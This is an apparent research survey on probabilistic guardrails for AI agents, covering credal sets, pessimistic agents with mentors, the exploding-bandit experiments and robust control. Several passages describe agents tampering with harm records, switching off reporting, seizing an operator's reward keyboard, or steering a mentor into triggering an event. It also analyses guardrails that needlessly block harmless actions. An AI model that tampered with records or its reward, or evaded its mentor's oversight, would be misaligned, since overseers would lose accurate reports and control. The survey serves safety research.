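Judging choices one at a time causes another problem. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the opposite. An agent using maximin would refuse each bet on its own, although taking both wins 5 for certain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga first argued that every rule for imprecise probabilities must permit refusing both bets, but critics found one that doesn't, and he acknowledged it. A guardrail that checks each action separately could still block two actions whose risks cancel out.

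### Dropping members that fit badly

One compromise is to keep the credal set but remove members that fit the data badly. In 1982, the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed something similar, assigning each distribution a degree of reliability and ignoring those below a threshold. Applying the relative-likelihood rule described earlier to the members of the set is a definite way to remove those that fit badly, and it doesn't require a prior over them.

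If the chemists allow hypothesis 3 any weight from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.15, then after eight negative tests the rule removes every member that started with a weight above about 0.86 on hypothesis 3. Updating the remaining members gives an upper harm probability of about 0.049 for the higher dose, so the guardrail accepts it. After seven negative tests, the upper probability would have been 0.087. The chemists can therefore start from complete ignorance and still learn from the tests. The rule also removes the members in which recording errors account for a long run of harmless reports.

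*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, a paper from October 2026, uses this kind of cut with neural networks. Searching through every network that fits the training data would be infeasible, so the method works on one case at a time. It compares the new case with the training examples, using the internal representation of a network that has already been trained, and gives similar examples more weight. The weighted examples provide a best estimate $\hat p$ of the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and their total weight $e$ measures how much evidence there is. With a threshold of α, the method keeps every distribution $p$ for which

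$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, p) \le \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{e}$$

The left-hand side, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $p$ is from the best estimate. If few training examples resemble the new case, $e$ is small and the credal set is large.

The paper's new decision rule minimizes the worst-case conditional value-at-risk across the credal set. Conditional value-at-risk is the average loss in a chosen share of the worst outcomes. Ordinary maximin also uses the worst distribution in the set, but it averages all the outcomes under that distribution, so it can permit a known, severe risk that is worth taking on average.

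In one experiment, an agent drives across a grid. The short route takes 8 steps and crosses three hazardous cells, each with a 0.1 chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives along it end in a crash. Its expected reward is still higher than that of a safe 26-step detour (20.4 against 14). The agent plans from records that contain between 1 and 50 observations of each hazardous cell and 1,000 of every other cell. The experiment used 150 sets of records, and each agent drove its planned route 1,000 times per set.

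An agent that maximized expected reward using its best estimates crashed in about 27% of drives. A second agent considered the worst tenth of outcomes but also used its best estimates, so it drove into the hazards as long as its records contained no crash. The agent with credal sets never crashed. It received the detour's reward of 14 every time, while the agent that maximized expected reward averaged 19.1.

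For cells without a recorded crash, the experiment's threshold of 0.15 gives nearly the same upper crash probabilities as Walley's model with $s$ = 2:

| Observations without a crash | Likelihood cut at 0.15 | Imprecise Dirichlet model, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0020 |

The cut gives an upper probability of 1 − 0.15^(1/N), which is close to 1.9/N when N is large. Choosing this threshold is therefore a lot like choosing $s$, and just as open to dispute. The small upper probabilities also add up to a worst-case crash probability of 0.046 over the detour's 25 intermediate cells. With fewer records of the ordinary cells, the detour might have looked too dangerous as well.

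A second experiment simulated hospital triage of patients who were healthy, had flu or had sepsis. The penalty was 20 for sending a septic patient home and 8 for admitting a healthy one to intensive care. Only about 6 of the 120 septic patients in the training data had an unusual presentation. Compared with decisions based on the best estimates, the credal method lowered the average penalty in the worst cases from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the overall average from 1.63 to 1.97. Applying the same decision rule to the best estimates, or to credal sets from an older method, roughly tripled the overall average because nearly everyone went to intensive care.

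With 30 of the unusual septic patients in the training data, most of this advantage disappeared. The best estimates then had a worst-case cost of 7.4, compared with 6.49 for the new credal method and 6.36 for the older one. So the method helps most when evidence is scarce, as its design suggests. But the triage experiment used a threshold of 0.95 and the driving experiment used 0.15, so a builder has little guidance on which threshold to choose. The paper also leaves open whether its credal sets can have formal guarantees.

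### Sets with a guaranteed error rate

*Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2025) reviews an approach to inference that uses no prior and is designed to limit how often its results are misleading. The approach is motivated by the false confidence theorem, which Balch and others proved in 2019. The theorem shows that any method that turns data into a single, smoothly spread probability distribution over a continuous unknown quantity tends to give high probabilities to some false hypotheses.

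Suppose a dose is harmful only if it is within 1 unit of some unknown critical value, and a measurement of that value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 50 units. With a flat prior, the posterior probability of harm can't exceed about 0.016, because the posterior is spread over a range much wider than the harmful band. A guardrail with a limit of 0.05 would accept the dose every time, even if the critical value were exactly equal to the dose. A less precise measurement would make the dose look even safer. A Bayesian can defend the 0.016 estimate if the flat prior reflects real knowledge, but not if someone chose that prior only by convention.

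A possibilistic model instead scores each hypothesis by how often the data would fit it at least as badly as they do now if it were true. Fit is usually measured by relative likelihood. Eight negative tests are the worst possible fit for hypothesis 3 and have a probability of 1/256 under it, so its score is about 0.004. If the chemists keep only the hypotheses that score above 0.01, they will drop hypothesis 3. The chance of this rule dropping hypothesis 3 if it is true is at most 1%. The score does not depend on the prior of 0.02, and splitting hypothesis 3 into variants that predict the same test results would not change it.

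The upper probability of a group of hypotheses is the highest score in the group. In the example with the critical value, a guardrail with a limit of 0.05 would therefore accept the dose only if the measurement were at least 99 units from that value. If the dose is harmful, the guardrail would accept it at most 5% of the time.

This basic guarantee applies only when the amount of data is fixed in advance. If the chemists recalculated the score after every test and stopped as soon as hypothesis 3 dropped out, the chance of error could exceed 1%, whereas the bound from Ville's inequality covers the whole run. Like the relative-likelihood rule, the method gets no information from the works' ordinary records, so without the laboratory tests the guardrail rejects the higher dose.

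## Harmful hypotheses that the data cannot rule out

A guardrail with a low cutoff blocks useful actions mainly because of hypotheses that fit all the data so far but predict harm from something nobody has tried. More data of the same kind doesn't weaken them, because when two hypotheses give the data the same probability, the ratio of their weights stays equal to the ratio of their priors. At the water works, hypothesis 1 is 45 times as probable as hypothesis 3. The two disagree about the higher dose, but another fifty years of ordinary doses would leave that ratio unchanged.

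More data can even increase the weight of a false hypothesis that predicts harm. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior of one in a million, and a false rival that fits all the data equally well has a prior of one in a billion. As the data rule out everything else, the true hypothesis's weight approaches 1 and the rival's rises to about one in a thousand. If the plausible set has a fixed minimum weight of 0.0001, the rival starts outside the set and ends up inside it.

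### A copy of the world with one change

Cohen and Hutter used hypotheses like this to prove a safety theorem about their pessimistic agent, which plans as if it will receive the lowest reward that any plausible hypothesis predicts. For any event E that has never happened, such as the first use of a certain chemical, let μ_E be a hypothesis that makes the same predictions as the true hypothesis μ until E happens and then predicts a reward of zero forever.

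Before E happens, $\mu$ and its copy $\mu_E$ give every observation the same probability, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value, $c_E = w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$. Only someone who causes E can refute the copy, and a single positive reward is then enough to do so.

The agent uses the coverage rule, so its plausible set contains every hypothesis with a posterior above 1 − β. While the copy is in the set, any action that triggers E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does not trigger E itself. It chooses a plan with a worst-case value above zero if one exists, and otherwise hands the decision to a mentor, who can be a person or a trusted program.

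The copy also has to stay in the set. By Ville's inequality, the weight of the truth stays above δ times its prior with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The copy's weight is always $c_E$ times that of the truth, so it stays above $c_E \times \delta \times w(\mu)$. Setting 1 − β equal to this limit and solving for δ gives the bound in Cohen and Hutter's Theorem 11:

$$P(\text{the agent ever triggers } E \text{ for the first time}) \le \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

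With $c_E$ = 10⁻³ and a prior of 10⁻² on the truth, the denominator of the bound is 10⁻⁵. For 99% assurance, 1 − β must be at most 10⁻⁷, so the agent has to be 99.99999% pessimistic. If the agent is only 95% pessimistic, the bound is 5,000, which guarantees nothing.

A supervised opening phase helps by raising the weight of the truth, but it leaves $c_E$ unchanged unless the mentor happens to cause E. If the weight rises from 0.01 to 0.5, then 1 − β can be as large as 5 × 10⁻⁶.

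$c_E$ depends on how many bits it takes to describe the event E. With a prior that halves for each extra bit, $c_E$ = 10⁻³ corresponds to about ten bits for the instruction to stop rewards once E happens. If the instruction took 100 bits, 1 − β would have to be about 8 × 10⁻³⁵ or less.

The theorem also holds only if the copy is among the agent's hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. The theorem then covers any event that a program can check for within similar limits. The designers don't have to know how to describe the event, so the theorem applies even to failures nobody has thought of.

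It also covers many of these events at once. If the weight of the truth stays high enough to keep one copy in the set, every other copy whose $c_E$ is at least as large stays in the set too. In the example, the 99% therefore applies jointly to all events with a $c_E$ of 10⁻³ or more.

### The same copies forbid harmless novelties

The proof does not require E to be bad. E could be the first delivery from a new supplier, since there is a copy of the world in which everything goes wrong after that delivery. If this copy is as short to describe as the copy for a poisonous chemical, the agent avoids both events equally. If the agent has a 99% chance of never causing a simple, unprecedented disaster, the same is true of a simple, unprecedented benefit, unless the mentor causes it first.

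A guardrail that estimates harm has the same problem. Suppose the works wants to buy from the new supplier, and a copy of hypothesis 1 predicts a 0.90 chance of harm from the first delivery. If the copy's prior is a thousandth of hypothesis 1's, its weight is about 0.0009. To keep hypothesis 3 in the set with 99% probability if it is true, the builder must set α below 0.0002. That also keeps the copy in the set, so the guardrail rejects the delivery. With α = 0.001, the guardrail would allow the delivery, but the upper bound on the chance of losing hypothesis 3 would rise from 1% to 5%.

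The builder could give copies about suppliers a lower prior than copies about toxic chemistry, and a workable guardrail probably needs something like this. But the builder would then have to know roughly which novelties are dangerous, and the theorem was attractive mainly because it didn't require that knowledge.

The first open problem Bengio and colleagues list is that simple hypotheses can fit even an arbitrarily large dataset while wrongly predicting that harmless actions will cause harm. They ask whether anyone can bound how much this hampers the agent. In an earlier essay, Bengio worries less about a neural network mistaking an implausible hypothesis for a plausible one than about it missing the correct hypothesis. He argues that the first error would only make the system more conservative than it should be, whereas the second could make it confidently wrong about harm. That ranking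 is reasonable if rejecting an action is always safe, but rejecting an action can also cause harm.

### When observation can't show cause

The copies may seem contrived, but ordinary questions about cause and effect lead to the same difficulty. Suppose the works' records show high doses and reported illness on the following shares of days:

| | Illness | No illness |
|---|---|---|
| High dose | 0.02 | 0.08 |
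| Normal dose | 0.01 | 0.89 |

One possible explanation is that high doses make people ill. This reproduces the table if the dose is high on 10% of days, and illness follows on 20% of those days and 1.1% of the others. Another is that the staff raise the dose when they hear of illness. This reproduces the table equally well if illness occurs on 3% of days, and the staff choose a high dose on two-thirds of those days and 8.2% of the others.

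If an agent proposes a high dose on its own initiative, the probability of illness is 0.20 if doses cause illness and 0.03 if the staff were only reacting to illness. The harm limit of 0.05 lies between these numbers, and more records of the same kind will never provide evidence for one explanation over the other.

In his essay, Bengio calls the set of causal graphs compatible with the same distribution of observations a Markov equivalence class. Setting the dose at random for a few months would settle the question here, but a guardrail that assumes the worst case would reject the experiment's high doses.

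### Whether harm happened or was only recorded

Sometimes a guardrail should keep two hypotheses that the data can't separate. The earlier example of false illness reports had two such hypotheses, one about actual illness and one about recorded illness. Suppose the hypothesis about recorded illness is twice as probable as the one about actual illness, and remains so while the records are accurate.

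An agent that can interfere with the records could exploit this. Bengio and colleagues describe hard-to-reach states of the world in which the system records that no harm occurred when it did. If the guardrail considered only the hypothesis about records, switching off the reporting system would look perfectly safe. With a low cutoff, the hypothesis about actual illness can still block the switch-off, provided it counts tampering as harm.

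This protection is strongest before the agent first succeeds in switching off the system. Suppose the agent switches it off and an outbreak goes unrecorded. If the blank record has a probability of 0.002 under the hypothesis about actual illness and 1 under the other hypothesis, the odds of the first against the second fall from 1:2 to 1:1,000. A second unrecorded outbreak lowers them to 1:500,000. With α = 0.0002, the guardrail keeps the hypothesis about actual illness after the first false record but drops it after the second.

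Cohen and Hutter informally discuss a similar case with rewards. An operator types the agent's reward on a keyboard. The reward might measure how satisfied the operators are, or it might be whatever number someone types. An ordinary Bayesian agent could benefit from seizing the keyboard once to find out which is true. The pessimistic agent judges the seizure by the less favorable hypothesis, under which the operators are unhappy and the reward is low, so it leaves the keyboard alone. Cohen and Hutter stress that this argument is not conclusive.

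### A mentor who acts when the agent won't

Cohen and Hutter, like Bengio and colleagues, suggest using a mentor to limit the damage from overcaution. If the mentor orders from the new supplier and nobody falls ill, a copy that predicted disaster with certainty immediately loses all its weight. A copy that gave harm a probability of 0.90 loses nine-tenths of its weight relative to a hypothesis that the delivery is safe.

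The mentor can't remove every such copy this way, because others predict harm from the second delivery, or ten years after the first. These take more bits to describe, so they have lower weights, and those that are complicated enough fall below the cutoff. The mentor may still have to act several times before the agent will take over a single kind of task.

Cohen and Hutter's agent decides when to ask its mentor by drawing one world model and one mentor model at random, according to their posterior weights. It calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. It lets the real mentor act if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if that worst-case value is zero.

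They prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds what the mentor would get, and that the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. Both results assume that the true world and the true mentor are among the agent's models, and that real rewards never fall below some fixed positive number. The results hold only in the limit, so the agent could perform badly or ask constantly for any finite length of time.

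The comparison with the mentor also starts from the agent's current state. An agent that has already ruined everything can therefore count as successful, because the mentor couldn't do any better from there. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) raises this as a major objection to such measures.

The agent can also outperform its mentor. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor flips a fair coin at each step, and heads earns a reward of 1 while tails earns 1/2. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

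But the same example exposes a gap in the safety theorem. Let E be the moment when an outside observer becomes 99% certain that the choices don't come from a fair coin. A mentor acting alone would probably never cause E, but with the pessimistic agent in charge it is sure to happen. If β is high enough for the theorem to cover E, the mentor must almost always make the final choice that triggers it. So an agent can create a situation in which one ordinary action by the mentor triggers the event.

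### More recent designs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the agent by having it average over its hypotheses instead of taking the worst case. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers a huge loss of −L possible. Once it is used to high rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. It lets a mentor act whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −L is enough to bring in the mentor, even if the rewards would otherwise be perfect.

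Over T steps, the number of steps on which the new agent falls noticeably behind its best mentor provably grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$. Cohen and Hutter proved no such rate and allowed only one mentor. The new agent also never triggers a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has. The guarantee doesn't weaken as the environment becomes more complex, whereas the earlier bound did.

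At random times, the agent lets one of its mentors act for a stretch so that it can learn from what the mentor does. In the schedule used for the proof, the chance of starting a stretch at step t is $t^{-1/3}$, and the stretches slowly get longer. If each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, the mentors are still acting about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about a quarter of the time around the billionth.

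A real system would only approximate the ideal Bayesian predictions behind these results. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, notes that the approximation errors can change when the agent hands over control, and that a planner tends to seek out situations where its model is too optimistic. A more cautious threshold can ensure that the approximate agent never skips a handover that the ideal one would make. But even if both agents hand over at the same moments, the approximate one may cause events that the ideal one would avoid.

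### How often a program had to ask

The travel agency experiment by Cohen and colleagues shows how rarely a cautious program may need help in an easy case. Each model of the employee contains twelve probabilities, four for each of the three clients, that describe how often she asks for features such as vegetarian options or a Michelin star. Each probability is 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

A client wanted a recommendation on about three-eighths of the 32,768 steps, and the program asked a question on roughly 487 of those steps, or about 4%. A client would quit once some other set of tastes explained the recommendations more than 100 times better than the client's own, but no client quit.

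A program with half a million models and a tiny cutoff can therefore still act. But every model in the experiment keeps the same probabilities throughout, so the employee's answers soon distinguish any two models that differ. No model matches the employee for 20,000 steps and then predicts something else. Guardrails become overcautious because of such models, so the experiment is only weak evidence about how often a guardrail would need help.

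Cohen and colleagues' limit on the cubed probabilities of asking also allows frequent questions. A program that asked with probability $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step t would satisfy such a limit, but it would ask roughly 2,000 questions in the first million steps and never stop entirely.

### When the questions can't run out

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking its mentor for help goes to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

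The proof divides situations into many kinds, each with its own safe action. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds and the agent makes a million decisions. It asks about 1,000 kinds and has to guess between two actions in the other 9,000. If a wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of getting through all the decisions safely.

The same paper has a positive result under two assumptions. The mentor's behavior must follow a pattern simple enough to learn from examples, and an action the mentor chose in one situation must be nearly as good in a similar one. The extra risk of catastrophe and the rate of questions then both go to zero. The agent needs no prior over world models, but the second assumption partly replaces one by ruling out worlds where a familiar-looking situation suddenly turns deadly.

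The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to agents that must also earn rewards, in worlds where some mistakes are permanent. The limit on the number of questions grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, a million steps would allow about 32,000 questions with one feature, 530,000 with ten and 930,000 with a hundred. The agent also has to recognize unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no current method can do.

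### What a human mentor can judge

Cohen and Hutter have the mentor act, rather than approve or veto the agent's proposals, because a person may not recognize that a proposed sequence of actions leads to disaster. A person acting alone might never stumble into such a sequence because it is too complicated. As Ebtekar and Cohen put it, the mentor only has to know a safe action.

This works well for tasks that people already do. But suppose an AI system designs a new catalyst for treating water and no chemist understands how it works. A hypothesis that predicts disaster from its first use will stay in the plausible set until somebody uses the catalyst, and a careful chemist acting alone never would. If the chemist, acting as the mentor, uses it because the system recommends it, the theorem still holds, since the mentor caused the event. But the theorem no longer protects against disaster, because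 that protection relied on the mentor's own judgment.

Cohen and Hutter give an informal reason to expect more from the agent. They think people very often fail to use patterns that are 99% likely to be real, and that a 99% pessimistic agent would use them. But in the numerical example above, the safety theorem required 99.99999% pessimism. Far fewer useful patterns are that certain, so an agent cautious enough for the guarantee might have a much smaller advantage over its mentor.

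A human mentor also has limited time and may not be available at all. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to use AI for a high-stakes purpose if no reliably safe mentor exists for it. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can always safely decline to act, for a reward of zero. If every situation it meets is far from its past experience, it can't safely find out which actions would be beneficial, and its average loss from missed opportunities or mistakes can't be guaranteed to shrink to zero.

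## Averaging over hypotheses compared with taking the worst case

Under the worst-case rule, a single far-fetched hypothesis in the plausible set can block an action. The averaging rule has no plausible set and counts every hypothesis in proportion to its weight. A single far-fetched hypothesis therefore rarely changes the decision, but a true hypothesis with very little weight rarely does either.

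### The case for averaging

Write $w_i$ for the posterior weight of hypothesis $i$ and $r_i$ for the harm probability it gives to the action. The averaging rule accepts the action if

$$\bar r = \sum_i w_i\,r_i \le C$$

None of the terms is negative, so the average is at least as large as any one of them. If weight times harm exceeds C for any one hypothesis, the rule rejects the action, whatever the others predict. The harm limit therefore acts partly as a cutoff. With C = 0.05, a hypothesis that predicts certain harm needs a weight above 0.05 to block an action alone. With C = 0.01, hypothesis 3 alone blocks the higher dose, because its weight times harm is 0.018. If C is one in a million, as it might be in a guardrail against catastrophe, hypotheses with tiny weights can block actions under this rule too.

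A builder who uses averaging doesn't have to choose α or β. Splitting a hypothesis into variants doesn't change the verdict either, as the example with four toxic by-products showed.

The rule also works as intended if the prior is right, meaning that the true hypothesis is a random draw from it. Each accepted action then has a harm probability of at most C given everything the guardrail knows, so the expected number of harmful actions among $n$ accepted ones is at most $n$C. The corresponding bound for the worst-case rule was δ + $n$C, where δ accounts for the chance that the true hypothesis drops out of the plausible set.

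### What averaging guarantees about the truth

Nature doesn't draw hypotheses from a builder's prior, so it's worth asking what averaging guarantees when one particular hypothesis is true. The average includes the term for the truth, $w_* r_*$, and can't be smaller than it. Dividing by the weight gives

$$r_* \le \frac{\bar r}{w_*}$$

For the higher dose, this bound is about 0.023 if hypothesis 1 is true, 0.26 if hypothesis 2 is true and 1.03 if hypothesis 3 is true. The last bound is uninformative because it is above 1.

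The true hypothesis's weight can also fall as data come in, but with probability at least 1 − δ it never drops below δ times its prior. With δ = 0.01, the weight of hypothesis 3 would stay at or above 0.0002. The average would then have to be at most 0.00001 to guarantee a true harm probability of at most 0.05. The weaker bound that Bengio and colleagues proved uses the largest product instead of the average. No product exceeds the average, so their bound is at least as tight.

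A better bound holds for the whole run. If the truth is a random draw from the prior, the expected number of harmful actions is at most $n$C, and hypothesis 3 is true in 2% of draws. Even if all the harm happened in those draws, the expected number under hypothesis 3 would be at most $n$C / 0.02. In general, it is at most $n$C divided by the prior probability of the true hypothesis. This bound assumes that the agent chooses its actions using only information that the guardrail also has. An agent that secretly knew hypothesis 3 was true could pick exactly the actions whose danger the guardrail underestimates. The worst-case guarantee doesn't need this assumption, because it covers every action the agent could propose.

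These bounds let us compare the two rules at the same total probability of harm. Earlier, the worst-case rule with a harm limit of C = 0.000001 and α just under 0.0002 kept that probability to 0.011 over 1,000 actions if hypothesis 3 was true. Averaging achieves the same with a harm limit of 0.00000022, about five times stricter. But if the true hypothesis has a prior of one in a million, the worst-case rule can keep its harm limit and lower α below 10⁻⁸, while averaging needs a harm limit of about 10⁻¹¹. Averaging would then reject any action with a risk above roughly one in 90 billion, even if every hypothesis agreed on that risk.

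So the worst-case rule can guard against an unlikely truth without becoming stricter about well-understood risks. Averaging has only C to adjust for both.

### How averaging dilutes a true warning

With an ordinary harm limit, averaging can approve something very dangerous. If hypothesis 3 is true, the higher dose is very dangerous, but averaging approves it because the other two hypotheses lower the estimated harm.

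The rule adjusts quickly after an accident. Harm from the higher dose is 45 times as probable under hypothesis 3 as under hypothesis 2, and 900 times as probable as under hypothesis 1. After one poisoning, the weight of hypothesis 3 would rise from 0.02 to about 0.88, and the average probability of harm from the next such dose would be about 0.79. Adjusting only after an accident might be acceptable if the harm is a mild rash, but it can't prevent a catastrophe that can only happen once.

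### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues compared averaging with other rules in the simulated game described earlier, which they call the exploding bandit. (In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, without knowing each one's average reward.) An episode lasts at most 25 steps. For each episode, the program draws new features for the ten arms and a new string of ten bits. The agent sees the features but not the string.

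An arm's average reward is the number of its features that the hidden string marks as valuable. Actual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, which counts as a death. The threshold is the expected average reward of the best arm, about 4.1. Pulling an arm with exactly this average makes the bandit explode half the time. The chance falls to 16% if the arm's average is one unit lower and to about 2% if it is two units lower. The arms with the highest average rewards are therefore the most dangerous, which Bengio and colleagues meant to resemble cases where profit conflicts with safety.

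The agent chooses at random but prefers arms that it expects to pay well. It is about 1.65 times as likely to choose an arm if its expected reward is one unit higher. Before each choice, a guardrail removes the arms it considers too risky. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting, with several harm limits and values of α, and compared four guardrails:

| Guardrail | Harm probability it compares with C |
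|---|---|
| Averaging | The average over all 1,024 strings, weighted by the posterior |
| Relative cutoff | The highest that any string in the plausible set gives |
| Largest product | The one given by the string with the largest weight times harm |
| "Cheating" | The true one, calculated from the hidden string |

The cheating guardrail shows what perfect knowledge would achieve, though it isn't available in practice. It had almost no deaths when C was small enough. At C = 0.1 it had many, since 25 steps with a harm probability of 0.1 each would end in death about 93% of the time. C would have to be about 0.002 to keep the risk for a whole episode to 5%. Averaging had no deaths at small values of C and frequent deaths at larger ones, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

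With α close to 1, the relative cutoff rarely rejected an arm, so deaths were frequent. The extra risk increased the reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 and high α, the reward began to fall because so many episodes ended early. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, even at larger harm limits, and both deaths and rewards were low. The largest-product guardrail was about as cautious, although the game violates the assumptions behind its theorem.

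A low α is so restrictive because, when α is below 1/1,024, the plausible set at the first step contains every string, including the one that marks all ten features as valuable. If that string were correct, an arm with three features would have a harm probability of about 0.13, so at C = 0.1 the guardrail accepts only arms with two features or fewer. In about 57% of episodes, none of the ten arms qualifies, and the episode ends before the agent acts. Averaging accepts arms with up to four features at the first step, and fewer than 1% of episodes have no such arm.

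Between the two extremes of α, the worst-case rule with the relative cutoff did about as well as averaging. Sometimes it had more deaths and a lower reward, and sometimes the opposite. But the theorem guarantees nothing at these middle settings, because in this game it requires α to be below about 0.001, or below about 0.00001 for 99% assurance. At α = 0.1, the plausible set starts with only ten of the 1,024 equally weighted strings, and the way the program breaks ties determines which ten.

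The experiment also favors averaging because the program draws the hidden string from the same uniform distribution that the agent uses as its prior. The average is therefore exactly the right probability given what the agent has seen. The worst-case rule is meant for cases where the prior gives far too little weight to the truth, and this experiment excludes them. Repeating the comparison with a prior that gives far too little weight to the dangerous strings would be useful.

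### The mean of the worst few percent

One reason to want a rule between the two is that averaging ignores whether accidents would happen together. Suppose 100 water works all consider the higher dose. If each faced a separate risk of 0.0205, about two of them would have an accident, and the chance of ten or more accidents would be below one in 10,000. But the risks are not separate, because the three hypotheses are about chemistry that is the same at every works. Hypothesis 3 has a probability of 2%, and if it is true, about 90 works will poison people. The expected number of accidents is 2.05 in both cases, so averaging treats them alike. Someone who would much rather have a few scattered accidents than one huge disaster needs a different rule.

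The agent in the driving experiment considered the average loss in the worst tenth of outcomes. A guardrail can do the same with hypotheses, by averaging over only the most pessimistic share $q$ of the posterior weight. With $q$ = 0.05, this includes all of hypothesis 3, which has a weight of 0.02, and 0.03 of the weight of hypothesis 2. The estimate for the higher dose is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.03 \times 0.02}{0.05} = 0.372$$

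In general, the estimate is the highest average that any new set of weights $v_i$ can give if no weight exceeds $w_i/q$:

$$R_q = \max_v \sum_i v_i\,r_i \qquad \text{with } 0 \le v_i \le \frac{w_i}{q} \text{ and } \sum_i v_i = 1$$

This is the ordinary average when $q = 1$ and approaches the worst case over all hypotheses as $q$ approaches 0. At $C = 0.05$, the guardrail rejects the higher dose unless $q$ is above about 0.40.

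This rule can have the same guarantee as the relative cutoff. If the truth has a weight of at least $q$, the worst share $q$ averages at least the truth's own harm probability, because one candidate share consists only of the truth. So if $q$ is less than δ times the prior of the truth, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the estimate is never too low during the run. Unlike with the relative cutoff, splitting hypothesis 3 into variants with the same harm probability doesn't change the estimate. But many unrelated far-fetched hypotheses with a combined weight of $q$ can now block an action together. And $q$ has to be as small as α was, so at 99% assurance for hypothesis 3 the estimate for the higher dose is again 0.90.

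### Smooth ambiguity aversion

Economists have a more gradual way of giving bad hypotheses extra influence. In *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) describe a person who is unsure which probabilities are right. The person works out the expected value of an option under each set of probabilities, applies a curved function φ to each result, and then averages. The shape of the curve determines how much the person dislikes this uncertainty. In a 2003 draft, they give the example of a manager who asks several experts for a venture's chance of success and has some idea of how credible each expert is. The manager may think there is a 20% chance that a certain expert is the best informed, but this figure rests on weaker grounds than the odds of a known lottery, so the manager may want to treat it with more caution.

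For a guardrail, the natural choice is a function that rises more and more steeply with the harm probability. The exponential function gives

$$R_k = \frac{1}{k}\,\ln \sum_i w_i\,e^{k r_i}$$

The strength $k$ sets the degree of caution. For the higher dose, the estimate rises from the average to the worst case as $k$ increases:

| Strength $k$ | Estimate for the higher dose |
|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.0205 |
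| 1 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.205 |
| 10 | 0.509 |
| 20 | 0.704 |
| No limit | 0.90 |

The guardrail starts to reject the dose when $k$ is just under 2.

This approach usefully separates belief from caution. The weights describe how credible the hypotheses are, and $k$ describes how much the builder wants to avoid relying on doubtful weights. In their draft, Klibanoff and colleagues criticize worst-case rules over a set because the set mixes the two. A plausible set with a cutoff also mixes them. If one builder uses α = 0.01 and another uses α = 0.05, they may disagree about the chemistry or only about how careful to be.

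### Robust control and relative entropy

The exponential average is also a kind of worst case. Imagine an opponent who can change the weights of the hypotheses to make an action look dangerous, but who pays a penalty for moving them away from the posterior. The estimate is the most the opponent can achieve:

$$R_k = \max_v \left\{ \sum_i v_i\,r_i - \frac{1}{k} \sum_i v_i \ln\frac{v_i}{w_i} \right\}$$

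The last sum is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the new weights and the posterior. With $k$ = 5, the opponent's best move for the higher dose is to raise the weight of hypothesis 3 from 0.02 to about 0.645, which raises the average harm probability to 0.581. Subtracting the penalty of 0.376 leaves 0.205, as in the table. *Bayesian Nonparametrics Meets Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* explains smooth ambiguity aversion in these terms. *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity* (2019) gives the same formula for costs, with the average and the worst case as its two limits.

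The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent use this kind of penalty in robust control, which looks for decisions that still work reasonably well if the underlying model is somewhat wrong. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004), a decision maker fears that the data come from a distorted version of a model, and relative entropy limits the size of the distortions considered. A distortion that is hard to detect from data incurs only a small penalty, so the decision maker takes it seriously.

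The penalty also gives a guarantee. The opponent could always put all the weight on the truth, at a cost of $\ln(1/w_*)/k$, so

$$r_* \le R_k + \frac{\ln(1/w_*)}{k}$$

The averaging bound divides by the weight of the true hypothesis, whereas this bound depends only on the logarithm of that weight, so a very low weight loosens it much less. If hypothesis 3 is true and its weight has fallen to 0.0002, the extra term is 8.5/$k$. Reducing that term to 0.01, however, requires a $k$ of about 850, which makes the rule nearly the same as taking the worst case over every hypothesis. Even at $k$ = 5 and C = 0.05, a hypothesis that predicts certain harm can block an action when its weight is about 0.002 and all the others predict no harm.

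A builder might also distrust the predictions within each hypothesis and let the opponent change those. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, consider both problems. If the opponent may change weights and predictions under a single common penalty, the solution depends only on the averaged prediction. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the estimate becomes

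$$\frac{1}{k}\,\ln\!\big(1 + \bar r\,(e^k - 1)\big)$$

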